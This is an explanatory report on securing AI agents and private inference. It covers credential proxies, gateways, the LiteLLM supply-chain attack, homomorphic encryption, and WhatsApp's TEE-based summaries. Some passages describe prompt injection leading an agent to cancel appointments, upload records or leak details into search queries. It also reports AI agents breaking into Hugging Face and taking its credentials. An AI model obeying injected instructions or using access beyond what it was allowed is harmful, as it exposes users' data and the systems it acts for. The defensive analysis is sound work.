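A stranger who tricks this agent into revealing its credentials will get only the placeholder. The stranger could also open his own account with a service the agent is allowed to use, put his API key in the email, and ask the agent to upload the patient's records with it. If the proxy replaces whatever key the agent supplies, the records will go to the operator's account instead of the stranger's.

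agentgateway (2026), a project that develops a gateway for agents, describes a more detailed design by Kenneth Hartman called Credential Broker 4 Agents. Hartman published it in March 2026 as a draft for the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it is a proposal and not an agreed standard. His design separates the component that approves a request from the component that supplies the credential. The approving component has to examine requests that may contain hostile text. If an attacker took it over, he could approve harmful requests, but he couldn't copy the keys.

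Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* recommends that the proxy fetch its credentials from a central secret store and that the operator isolate the proxy from the agent. Infisical sells such a store, but the advice is sensible, because a proxy that kept its keys in a file the agent could open would not protect them from the agent.

Operators should check which credentials a proxy covers. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, the agent sends its model requests to a local address, and a gateway adds the model company's API key. But for some other services, including GitHub, OpenShell appears to put credentials into the sandbox as environment variables. So even if the agent can't leak the model key, it might still be able to leak a GitHub credential, which a thief could perhaps use to change the operator's code.

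These descriptions come from companies and projects with products to promote. They explain how the proxies should work, but establishing how often the proxies fail would require independent tests.

Some agents run on the model developer's servers and need access to a customer's systems. The developer usually stores the customer's credentials to provide this access, so one break-in could expose many customers. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes an alternative for Claude Tag, an agent product in public beta. Claude Tag identifies itself to the customer's systems with a short-lived signed token, so Anthropic doesn't have to store a credential for those systems. The customer decides what the token allows and can cut off access by changing its own settings.

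### How an agent can misuse access without holding the key

The booking agent can still do harm without a key. If it follows a stranger's emailed instruction to cancel all the patient's appointments, the proxy will add the real key to each cancellation. *Agents with zero credentials* (2026), by Context, a company that runs agents in sandboxes, calls this the main danger because an agent acts with somebody's access to customer records, databases and internal services.

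Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The program has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it. Workload identity doesn't solve the problem. Molleti points out in *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key* that it identifies the program, not the user the program is acting for. If the booking agent serves 10,000 patients through one service account, the clinic's system receives the same identity every time, so the clinic can't tell when the agent asks for the wrong patient's appointments.

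A delegated token fixes that part. The patient logs in to the clinic's system and agrees to let the agent act for them. The clinic issues a token that names the patient, lists the permitted actions (the token's scope) and expires after a set time. The proxy attaches this token to the agent's requests during that patient's session. A request for another patient's appointments will fail, even if a stranger has completely fooled the agent.

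Context applies a similar limit to the sandbox itself. At the start of each session, the sandbox receives a single key that covers only the session's agent and workspace, and the actions the agent is allowed to take.

Even a narrow scope can't separate a cancellation the patient wants from one a stranger wants, because both use the same permission. The operator could leave cancellations out of the scope, but that would make the agent less useful.

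Limiting where an agent can connect reduces another risk, that it will send data to an outsider. Loganathan describes rules that restrict an agent to approved services and sources of software packages. These rules would let the booking agent reach the patient's mailbox and the clinic but not a stranger's server. However, data can also leave through an approved service. If the agent is allowed to send email, a stranger can ask it to email him the medical records. Read-only access to the mailbox would prevent this, and an agent that only books appointments may not need to send email at all.

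For actions that are hard to undo, the proxy can hold the request until the patient approves it. The approval screen should show the request itself, with the clinic, the date and the word "cancel", because a summary written by the agent could be misleading if a stranger has influenced the agent. A patient who has to confirm every search for a free appointment will soon stop reading the approval screens, so it makes more sense to ask only about cancellations, payments and messages to new recipients.

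### One gateway for many models

If an organisation has thirty internal programs that each use a separate key for each of five model companies, it has 150 keys to manage. A model gateway is a server that the programs call instead of calling the companies directly. It stores one key for each company and adds the right one to each request. The programs identify themselves to the gateway with credentials that work nowhere else.

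An administrator can then replace a model company's key in one place. The gateway can also log which program sent each request and limit how much each program spends.

The gateway is also a much more valuable target for attackers. An intruder who breaks into one of the thirty programs in the first arrangement gets at most five keys, and the organisation can revoke them without disturbing the other 29 programs. An intruder in the gateway gets the keys that every program depends on, and can probably read all the prompts and answers that pass through it. If the gateway fails, all thirty programs lose access to their models.

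Attackers can also get in through the gateway's software. Organisations build gateways with LiteLLM, an open-source package that gives programs a single interface to models from many companies. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports that it had 95 million downloads in a month. Far fewer organisations use it, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code appears to have searched the computer for:

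- environment variables, where operators often keep the API keys for their models
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts
- SSH keys, which let people log in to servers
- tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers
- database passwords

It then sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

Gateways running LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the whole gateway) were safe because that image uses fixed versions of its components. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were also safe. People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without specifying a version were at risk. Some may not have known they had it, since other software, such as tools for building agents, can install LiteLLM automatically.

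Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first release at 10:39. It also says researchers at FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, discovered it at 11:48. If that is right, 40 minutes is too short, because the attack was discovered more than an hour after the first release. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, which is the safer period to use.

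Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, wrote *Security Townhall Updates* while the investigation was still under way. They think the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used by their automated build system. The system didn't specify which version of Trivy to install, so it picked up one that attackers had tampered with. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were long-lived and stored in environment variables. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

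LiteLLM deleted or replaced the affected keys and paused new releases until 30 March. It planned to run the scanner and the publishing step in separate environments, and to publish with short-lived credentials through PyPI's Trusted Publisher system, a form of workload identity. The separation is essential because a malicious scanner running alongside the publishing step could request a short-lived credential and publish a bad version before the credential expired.

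LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. An organisation with five model keys on one gateway could replace them quickly, but it also had to replace any cloud credentials and database passwords that the malicious code could reach.

A gateway can hold fewer secrets if it uses workload identity with the model companies that support it. Malicious code that copies the gateway's environment variables then won't get long-lived keys for those companies. Programs that call the gateway can also use workload identity to authenticate to it. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to many companies' models, describes this option for its business customers in *Workload identity federation*. Malicious code that stays on the gateway can still request new tokens and read prompts, so the organisation also needs to pin the gateway's software versions and check updates before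 installing them.

A gateway is probably worth the risk for an organisation that runs dozens of programs and has staff to maintain the gateway. The operator of the medical-letter app, which has one relay and uses one model company, would gain little from a gateway and would have another server to protect.

### The credentials Hugging Face had to replace

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* explains that the agents were running models that OpenAI was testing at the time. OpenAI lists the kinds of credential they obtained:

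- credentials for production databases
- three types of token for the company's internal messaging platform
- a private key for its code repository
- a key for a cloud service account
- a key for its corporate VPN, the private network that staff use
- dozens of API keys for other companies' services

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and had begun replacing others as a precaution. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its own investigation, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

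Replacing so many kinds of credential takes a lot of work. When a database password changes, every program that uses the database needs the new one. Replacing dozens of outside API keys may mean dealing with dozens of companies. A secret store makes this easier because programs can fetch the new values from it.

Hugging Face also rebuilt the affected machines, tightened its rules on what may run on its server clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It recommended that users replace their access tokens while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

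SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, minimal permissions and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. Short-lived credentials would have helped only in part. The intrusion lasted about four days, according to Help Net Security, so a one-hour token taken on the first day would have expired long before the last. But agents that still had access to a server could have obtained a new token each time. Minimal permissions limit what an intruder can do even if nobody notices the intrusion quickly. A program that never sends staff messages doesn't need a messaging token, and if it isn't allowed to fetch one, an intruder who takes over the program can't fetch one either.

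## Can a model compute on data it cannot read?

A break-in at the developer would put users of the medical-letter app at less risk if the developer's server could explain a letter without decrypting it.

A model cannot do useful computation on data protected by ordinary encryption. A good cipher turns a medical letter into bytes that look random, and encrypting the same letter twice produces two unrelated strings. A model trained on normal text can't interpret them. Training on ciphertext wouldn't help either, because the ciphertext has no pattern to learn, and a model that could find a diagnosis in it would have broken the cipher.

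Some kinds of encryption, however, let a server do arithmetic on numbers it can't see. A language model is a long series of calculations, so a server can in principle carry them all out this way and return an answer that only the user can decrypt. The answer still depends on what the letter says, and in that sense the model processes the plaintext, although the server never sees it.

### Splitting the input between two servers

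One way to hide a number from a server is secret sharing, in which the client splits the number into pieces that mean nothing separately. Suppose a tiny model has the weights (3, 2) and the input is (5, 7). The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so the answer is 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. A phone can get this answer from two servers without showing the input to either:

1. The phone splits the input into the shares (1, 4) and (4, 3), which add up to (5, 7), and sends one share to each server.
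2. One server computes 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11.
3. The other computes 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18.
4. The phone adds the two results and gets 29.

Shares this small reveal something about the inputs. If the phone used only positive numbers, the operator of the server with (4, 3) could tell that the inputs were at least 4 and 3. Real systems choose random shares and let sums wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 100, the phone could split 5 into 62 and 43, which add up to 105 and wrap around to 5. The 62 alone reveals nothing about the input, because the other share could bring the total to any number from 0 to 99.

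The method worked because the model only multiplied by known weights and added. Language models also have nonlinear steps, where this fails. A simple example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the two servers' shares are 10 and -13. The shared value is -3, so its ReLU is 0. If each server applies ReLU to its own share, they get 10 and 0, which add up to 10. The correct result depends on whether the sum is negative, and neither server can compute the sum from its own share.

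The servers therefore have to exchange messages that let them finish the calculation without revealing their shares. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. *SecureRouter* (2026) explains that servers can add shared numbers separately but have to communicate to multiply them. For steps that depend on a condition, it uses oblivious transfer, which lets one party pick an item from another's list without revealing which one.

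Multiplying two hidden numbers is common in language models, because the attention step compares tokens by multiplying numbers that both come from the prompt. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, use a standard trick called a Beaver triple. To multiply *x* = 5 by *y* = 7, it works like this:

1. Before the prompt arrives, the two parties receive shares of two random numbers, say *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and of their product, *c* = 6. Neither party knows the numbers themselves.
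2. The parties use their shares to work out *x* - *a* = 3 and *y* - *b* = 4, and reveal these differences to each other. The differences give nothing away because *a* and *b* are random and nobody uses them again.
3. Each party computes its share of *c* + 3*b* + 4*a* + 3 × 4. The shares add up to 6 + 9 + 8 + 12 = 35, which is 5 × 7.

A large model needs a huge number of these exchanges, so the network can easily become the bottleneck.

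### Calculating with ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The client encrypts its input and keeps the key, the server computes on the ciphertext, and the client decrypts the result. Yang and Liu (2026), in *CipherGenome*, use a full-size version of the following scheme, in which the client's secret is the number 123 and everything wraps around at 10,000:

1. To encrypt 5, the client writes it as 500, which leaves room for small errors. It picks a random number, 31, and a small random error, 2. It then computes 500 + 2 - 31 × 123, which wraps around to 6,689. The ciphertext is the pair (31, 6689).
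2. To encrypt 7, the client does the same with the random number 58 and the error -1, and gets (58, 3565).
3. The server multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 2, and adds them. The result is (209, 7197).
4. The client computes 7,197 + 209 × 123, which wraps around to 2,904. It divides by 100 to get 29.04, which is close enough to 29.

The server has applied the weights (3, 2) without learning the input. A real secret has to be much longer than 123, which anyone could find by trying every number. Yang and Liu use a secret with 2,048 parts. Without the small errors, an attacker who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could find the secret with school algebra.

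Most research on encrypted language models uses a scheme called CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works with fractions and gives approximate results, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors. It also packs many numbers into separate slots of one ciphertext, up to 32,768 with the settings researchers commonly use for language models. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, and it can rotate the slots. For example, if a ciphertext contains (5, 7), multiplying it by (3, 2) gives (15, 14). Rotating the result gives (14, 15), and adding the rotated and unrotated versions gives 29 in both slots.

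The server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row. In the example above, 5 and 7 appear as 500 and 700. Their product is 350,000, which represents 35 at a scale of 10,000 instead of 100. CKKS divides the product to return to the old scale, but this also lowers the limit at which numbers wrap around. After enough multiplications, the limit is too low for another. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it can still take. Multiplying by a weight such as 0.37 also uses up a level, because the weight has to be scaled up too.

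A step called bootstrapping restores the levels. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key in advance. The server uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a fresh ciphertext of the same numbers without revealing them. In the system described in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a bootstrap leaves 13 usable levels and takes 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. That is roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication, so much of the research aims to reduce the number of bootstraps.

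### Polynomials in place of softmax

CKKS can only add and multiply, so it can compute polynomials but not exponentials, divisions or square roots. Softmax, which a language model uses in every attention step, raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1. Researchers replace such functions with polynomials that give nearly the same results.

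For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 approximates *e* to the power *x*. When *x* is 0.5, it gives 1.646 and the correct value is 1.649, but when *x* is 5, it gives 39 and the correct value is 148. More terms would widen the useful range but require more multiplications and therefore more bootstraps.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, look for the polynomial with the smallest worst-case error over a chosen range. They cite a standard bound under which the number of terms needed can grow in proportion to the width of the range. Every slot has to use the same polynomial, so a few unusually large numbers can widen the range and slow the whole calculation.

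Fan and colleagues use two methods from earlier work to handle outliers, which are very large values inside the model. Language models tend to produce outliers at the start of a text, so the server puts a fixed public prefix before the prompt and computes that part in advance without encryption. Other outliers come from a few of the model's internal dimensions. To keep any single dimension from dominating, they mix the dimensions and build the mixing into the weights beforehand.

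They choose the ranges by running the model on sample texts. An unusual prompt could still produce a value outside the range, where the polynomial may be badly wrong, so they add safety margins.

Replacing a model's nonlinear steps with polynomial approximations doesn't seem to make it much worse. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The modified model scored 71.57% on a test of recognising paraphrases, compared with 71.32% for the original, and predicted Wikipedia text equally well.

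### Why is it hard to choose the next token?

A language model generates text by scoring every token in its vocabulary, choosing one, and using it as input for the next step. Finding the highest score requires comparisons, which CKKS can't do directly.

The server also has to look up the chosen token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Normally it reads one row of a table, but here the choice is encrypted, so it can't select the row directly. Instead it makes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token, then multiplies the whole table by that list, which turns every row to zero except the chosen token's.

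The ones and zeros are only approximate, though. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the list might be (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) when it should be (0, 1, 0). The server then gets mostly the right embedding, with a little of the other two mixed in. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no homomorphic method can remove this error completely for random sampling, a common way to choose tokens. A polynomial changes smoothly, so it cannot exactly reproduce a choice that jumps from one token to another.

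The errors build up as each token feeds into the next. In an example from Rho and colleagues, a model asked to introduce itself began a confused story about a university in Moscow and ended up repeating "MS" over and over. Their method mostly blends tokens that are neighbours in the vocabulary, so they reorder the vocabulary to put tokens with similar meanings next to each other. Blending "connect" with "connection" does less damage than blending it with an unrelated word.

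Kanpak and Unat use a different method to select tokens, always taking the one with the highest score. Their encrypted model usually chose the same token as an ordinary copy, but it could pick the runner-up when the top two scores were close. In a test of a small model at 13 prompt lengths, the encrypted version chose a different token at one length. They used random weights, which don't affect speed, so the tests give little indication of how often an encrypted trained model would choose the wrong token.

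The server could also let the client choose each token. It would send the encrypted scores to the user's phone, which would decrypt them, pick a token, encrypt its embedding and send it back. Kanpak and Unat object that this would save the server only 2.2% of its time and, by their estimate, keep the client online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens. But the problem is mainly that the server is slow. A phone that shows an answer word by word is online anyway, so this would be reasonable if each token took a fraction of a second.

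### How long does an encrypted answer take?

Kanpak and Unat's AR-HE runs the whole process on the server, including the choice of each token. They tested it in October 2026 on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with only about 124 million parameters. Yu and colleagues' Cachemir (February 2026) produces tokens with the much larger Llama-3-8B. Other systems only process the prompt, the step before the model starts writing. They include Themis, from Fan and colleagues, and TurboFHE, which You, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed to divide the work among several GPUs.

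| System | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | Process the prompt | One H100 | 4,630 seconds |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | Produce each further token | One H100 | 544 seconds |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | Produce one token | One A100 | 1.61 minutes |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
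| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | Process a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |

At Cachemir's speed, a 500-token answer would take about 13 hours and occupy a GPU throughout. Each token takes nearly 500 times as long as the 200 milliseconds per word that Chrapek and colleagues treated as a comfortable reading speed when they tested TEEs.

Cachemir is faster than AR-HE with a model more than sixty times the size, but the two results aren't directly comparable. AR-HE was timed over complete steps with a context of about 33 tokens, and it chose each token under encryption. Cachemir's time is the sum of separate timings for parts of the model, for a text that grows from 64 tokens to 512. It excludes the work of choosing tokens, which come from outside the encrypted calculation. The GPUs also differ, although the A100 is the older and generally slower one.

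Choosing the tokens explains little of the gap. Kanpak and Unat estimate that AR-HE would spend 1,569 seconds per token on bootstraps alone if it ran Llama-3-8B, and that leaving the choice to the client would avoid only 1.5% of them. Most of the gap probably comes from how the systems pack numbers into ciphertexts and how often they bootstrap.

AR-HE's time of 4,630 seconds for the prompt may also be higher than necessary. Kanpak and Unat report elsewhere in the paper that two of their improvements cut the prompt step by about 81% for a 32-token prompt. That would reduce it to about 15 minutes, so the reported time seems to come from a run without those improvements.

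Progress has been fast. Fan and colleagues' baseline, a version of an earlier method, took 1,652 seconds to process the same prompt on the same GPU, more than four times as long as Themis and seventeen times as long as TurboFHE. But the 128-token prompt is only about a hundred words, and many hospital letters are longer. The leading commercial models are also far larger than Llama-3-8B. By Kanpak and Unat's formula, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would need about 1.6 hours of bootstrapping per token, even with a very short prompt.

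Memory is another obstacle. Yu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes once the server converts them into the form CKKS needs. The model also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 GB. Without encryption, a server can fit the same model on one GPU and serve many people.

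### Faster designs and what they assume

Designs that give the client some of the work can avoid the slowest parts of homomorphic encryption. Yang and Liu's CipherGenome runs a 15.1-billion-parameter model of DNA. The client keeps the 4% of the model that decides how to process each token, and the servers handle the large weighted sums that make up the rest. At each layer:

1. The client encrypts its intermediate numbers and sends them to the servers.
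2. The servers multiply the ciphertext by their weights and return the result.
3. The client decrypts it, does the nonlinear step exactly, encrypts the new numbers and sends them back for another multiplication.

The client does the nonlinear steps on plaintext, so the system needs no polynomial approximations or bootstrapping. It processed 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100s, compared with 1.33 seconds without encryption. The ciphertext reveals nothing about the DNA, even if the servers share everything they receive.

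But the weights have to be public, so a developer couldn't use this design for a secret model. The system also sends about 9 MB per token, or 9 GB for the whole test. Over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, the transfer alone would take about 12 minutes. The client used 6.3 GiB of GPU memory, which would suit a hospital's workstation better than a patient's phone. The test also covers only reading a sequence, not writing an answer.

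Zhu and colleagues' FESC combines both methods. The server computes the weighted sums on ciphertext, and the client and server compute the nonlinear steps together using secret sharing. This protects the server's weights from the client and the client's document from the server. FESC processed a 2,048-token document in 77.3 minutes on one A100 and in 36 minutes on four. It used a 12-layer Mamba model, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the attention step in models like Llama compares every pair of tokens. FESC outputs a single prediction about the document, such as a category, rather than a written explanation.

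When two servers share the secrets, the client can send its shares and wait for the result. *FuseFSS* (2026) tests this with one GPU per server. It needs new keys for every request, so it reports their generation time and size separately from the request time. Comparisons that count only the request time understate how much time and data such systems need.

The two servers must not collude, because anyone with both shares can add them up and read the prompt. This is easy to assume in FESC, where one of the two parties is the client, who has no reason to help the server read the client's own data. The assumption is harder to justify when two companies run the servers. An intruder could break into both, or a court could order both to hand over their shares. If both companies rent machines from the same cloud company, that company might be able to read both shares.

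FESC, *FuseFSS* and *SecureRouter* also assume that every party is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the agreed steps but may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. AR-HE and Themis assume the same about their single server. A dishonest server could run a cheaper model than it promised, and these systems give the user no way to detect this.

### Limits that faster hardware won't remove

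In the single-server designs, the key that decrypts the answer stays on the client, so the developer can't recover an answer for a user who has lost the key. The operator of the medical-letter app might prefer to hold the key itself so that patients can read their answers on any device. But then the operator could also read the answers, along with any encrypted letters it obtained.

A server also can't act on a result it can't read. This doesn't matter for the letter, because the explanation goes straight back to the patient. But the clinic's system needs a readable booking request, so the patient's phone would have to decrypt the booking agent's decision and contact the clinic itself. Similarly, a bank's server could check an encrypted payment for fraud, but it couldn't block the payment until somebody decrypted the result.

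AR-HE's server can't tell when an answer is finished, because it can't read the special token that normally marks the end. The client therefore has to set the number of tokens in advance. If it asks for a full page, a one-sentence answer takes as long to generate as a page.

Encryption also hides misuse. Developers usually check prompts and answers for dangerous requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *HE-Guardrail* that a server working on encrypted prompts can't see these attacks, even when they succeed. To protect Llama-3-8B, they adapted three existing checks to run under encryption. One examines the prompt, and the other two look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model.

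Each check produces an encrypted number *g*, which is close to 1 if the request seems safe and close to 0 if it doesn't. The server then computes:

*g* × (the model's answer) + (1 - *g*) × (a standard refusal)

The user gets the answer if *g* is 1 and the refusal if *g* is 0, and the server never learns which. Since *g* is only approximate, a blocked reply can still contain some of the answer. With *g* = 0.01, the user's device receives 99% refusal and 1% forbidden answer, and a determined user could extract the 1%. The server therefore adds random noise to blocked replies to mask what remains of the answer.

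Min and colleagues report that the encrypted checks make nearly the same decisions as the ordinary versions. But a developer who can't see the verdicts can't suspend an account for repeated attempts or study a new jailbreak to block it. If someone tried a thousand versions of a forbidden request, the developer would see only how many requests the account had sent.

Finally, the server can usually read the weights. Kanpak and Unat, Fan and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all give the server the weights in plaintext. This suits a developer that runs its own servers. It wouldn't work for the bank with the loan files, because the bank could copy the weights. Encrypting the weights too would slow the calculation further, because a server can multiply a ciphertext by a plaintext number faster than by another ciphertext.

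### Is scrambling the prompt good enough?

Some researchers have tried scrambling the prompt instead of encrypting it, so that the server can run the model at close to its normal speed. For example, a client might shuffle the numbers that represent its tokens, or mix them using a secret formula, and undo the effect when the answer comes back. However, the scrambled numbers may still contain patterns from the text.

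The numbers inside a model do little to hide its input by themselves. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs prompts from the intermediate results passed between machines running parts of the same model. In one example, it reconstructed "was filmed in support of the song" as "is filmed for supports of The song". Yang and Liu found the same weakness in their DNA model. A server that handled only a small part of the first layer could recover 99.8% of the input tokens without encryption, but did no better than chance with it.

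Scrambling makes these attacks harder, but researchers have beaten some of the schemes. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, which scrambles a server's cache of earlier tokens. The attacker first runs a chosen 2,048-token text through the system to learn how it scrambles each token. In the tests, the attack then recovered every token in other prompts, though not always in the right order. A language model could put the tokens back into a plausible order, which restored much of the meaning. The attacker has to repeat the first step for each model and each secret setting, so changing the secret setting often might help.

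*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies the prompt's internal numbers, *H*, by a secret table of numbers, *A*, so that the server receives only the product *AH*. The server couldn't work backwards if *H* were random in a particular way, because infinitely many combinations of *A* and *H* would give the same product. But *H* comes from real text, whose words are related to one another. The paper therefore tests the scheme with an attack model of about 60 million parameters, trained to look for those relationships. This test is useful, but even if the attack fails, a larger or better-designed one might succeed.

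New scrambling schemes keep appearing, such as *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026). CKKS has an advantage over them because breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers have studied for years. A new scrambling method has usually been tested only against the attacks its inventors thought of. It may be acceptable for mildly private text, but medical letters need stronger protection because whoever runs the server can keep the scrambled text and attack it later with better methods.

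Masking, a related approach, adds random numbers to the data and subtracts their effect afterwards. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, use it in a system called Talaria, which keeps the prompt in a TEE and sends the large multiplications to an ordinary GPU. With the weights (3, 2) and the input (5, 7) again, a simplified version works like this:

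1. In advance, the TEE asks the GPU to apply the weights to a public pattern, (1, 1), and stores the result, 5.
2. When the input arrives, the TEE picks a secret number, 20, adds (20, 20) to the input, and sends (25, 27) to the GPU.
3. The GPU applies the weights and returns 3 × 25 + 2 × 27 = 129.
4. The TEE subtracts 20 × 5 = 100 and gets 29.

In tests by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, masking reduced the share of tokens that attackers could reconstruct from more than 97.5% to 1.34%. But the mask in the example doesn't hide the difference between the two numbers from the GPU. The second is 2 more than the first, as in the original input. Talaria's published formula seems to have the same problem on a larger scale. It builds every mask from fewer public patterns than the data has dimensions, so a server that knows the patterns could cancel the mask in the remaining dimensions. The paper says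 that its masks cover every dimension, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

Talaria also depends on a TEE to hold the prompt and remove the masks. A developer that trusts TEEs can run the whole model inside one, using a protected GPU. For now, this is a far more practical way to keep prompts private than homomorphic encryption.

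## Can a cloud model process private messages that its provider cannot read?

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipients' phones can decrypt them. Its owner, Meta, carries the messages but can't read them. A feature that summarises unread messages seems to need an exception, because a large model on Meta's servers has to process the text to write the summary.

Meta's solution, Private Processing, sends the text to trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Meta's data centres. These TEEs hide users' messages from Meta itself, which owns the model, writes the software and controls the building, whereas the TEE in the earlier bank example hid the developer's weights from the bank. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) explains the design.

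### One request for a summary

Suppose a user asks for a summary of 80 unread messages in a family chat about a relative's illness:

1. In advance, the app gets an anonymous credential from Meta. Meta checks that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp, but can't recognise the credential when the app later uses it.
2. The app encrypts an opening message for Meta's gateway and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. The relay removes the phone's internet address and passes the message on.
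3. The gateway decrypts the outer layer, checks the credential and chooses a TEE without knowing who the user is. It can't read the layer inside.
4. The TEE sends the phone an attestation report. The phone checks that the hardware is genuine and that the software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, another infrastructure company. If a check fails, the phone closes the connection.
5. The phone and the TEE agree on a session key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the 80 messages.
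6. The TEE decrypts the messages and sends them over another attested connection to a second TEE, where the model writes the summary.
7. The first TEE encrypts the summary and returns it to the phone. Neither TEE keeps the messages after the session.

The messages are in plaintext in the memory of both TEEs and of the second TEE's GPU. The model processes them normally, without the homomorphic encryption described earlier.

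For a follow-up question, the phone has to resend the earlier conversation. Meta also turned off the feature that would let the model reuse intermediate results from one request in the next. Some logs leave the TEEs, but filters are meant to release only approved types of entry that contain no user data.

### How the phone and the TEE agree on a key

The phone and the TEE never send each other the session key. They each compute it, using a method called Diffie–Hellman. A version with very small numbers starts from two public numbers, 5 and 23:

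1. The phone picks a secret number, 3. It divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
2. The TEE picks the secret number 4. It divides 5⁴ by 23 and sends the remainder, 4.
3. The phone raises the TEE's number to its own secret, giving 4³ = 64. Divided by 23, this leaves 18.
4. The TEE does the same with the phone's number, giving 10⁴ = 10,000, which also leaves 18.

Both now have the key 18. To find the key, someone who saw only the 10 and the 4 would have to work out one of the secrets, which today's computers can't do with numbers as large as those used in practice.

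The phone can't verify from this exchange alone that it has reached a TEE. Meta's gateway could agree on one key with the phone and another with the TEE, then read everything they send each other. To prevent this, the TEE signs its part of the exchange with a key that its attestation report authenticates, much as in the bank's case.

The phone and the TEE use a new session key each time, so an attacker who later breaks into the TEE can't decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. A future quantum computer might be able to decrypt it. Meta told auditors in 2025 that it was working on protection against this.

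### What each company learns

| Party | What it learns from the request |
|---|---|
| Fastly | The user's internet address, and the time and size of the encrypted traffic |
| Cloudflare | Nothing, because Meta's server supplies the log's signatures to the phone |
| Meta, outside the TEEs | That a genuine WhatsApp user sent a request, and its time and size |
| AMD and NVIDIA, which make the chips | Nothing |

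Fastly and Meta could combine their records to link a user to a request, though they couldn't read the request. Their contract is supposed to prevent them from combining records this way.

The table describes a request that travels entirely through the relay. For some features, the phone connects directly to Meta's servers once the gateway has chosen a TEE. Meta may then see the user's IP address, but the messages stay encrypted.

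Web search is a more serious exception because it sends plaintext out of the TEE. If a response requires recent information, the model generates a search query and sends it to Meta, which passes it to a search company. A query about the relative's illness might name a drug or a hospital. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and says it doesn't link the queries to the user's identity. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

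Someone in the chat could also post a message that tricks the model into putting private details in a query. The five-query limit is partly meant to reduce this risk. The features do share data with outsiders when web search is on, which contradicts Meta's claim elsewhere in the white paper that they share nothing and that prompt injection therefore can't expose data.

### How a public log can expose a dishonest provider

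The bank could ask to inspect the program that would read its loan files. WhatsApp's users can't realistically do that, so they rely on researchers to check the software for everyone. Phones connect only to software versions whose fingerprints are in the log, so Meta can't secretly give one user a version that copies messages.

A malicious version of the software could still work for a while if Meta added it to the log. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) call the intended standard "eventual transparency", meaning that someone is likely to discover malicious code sooner or later.

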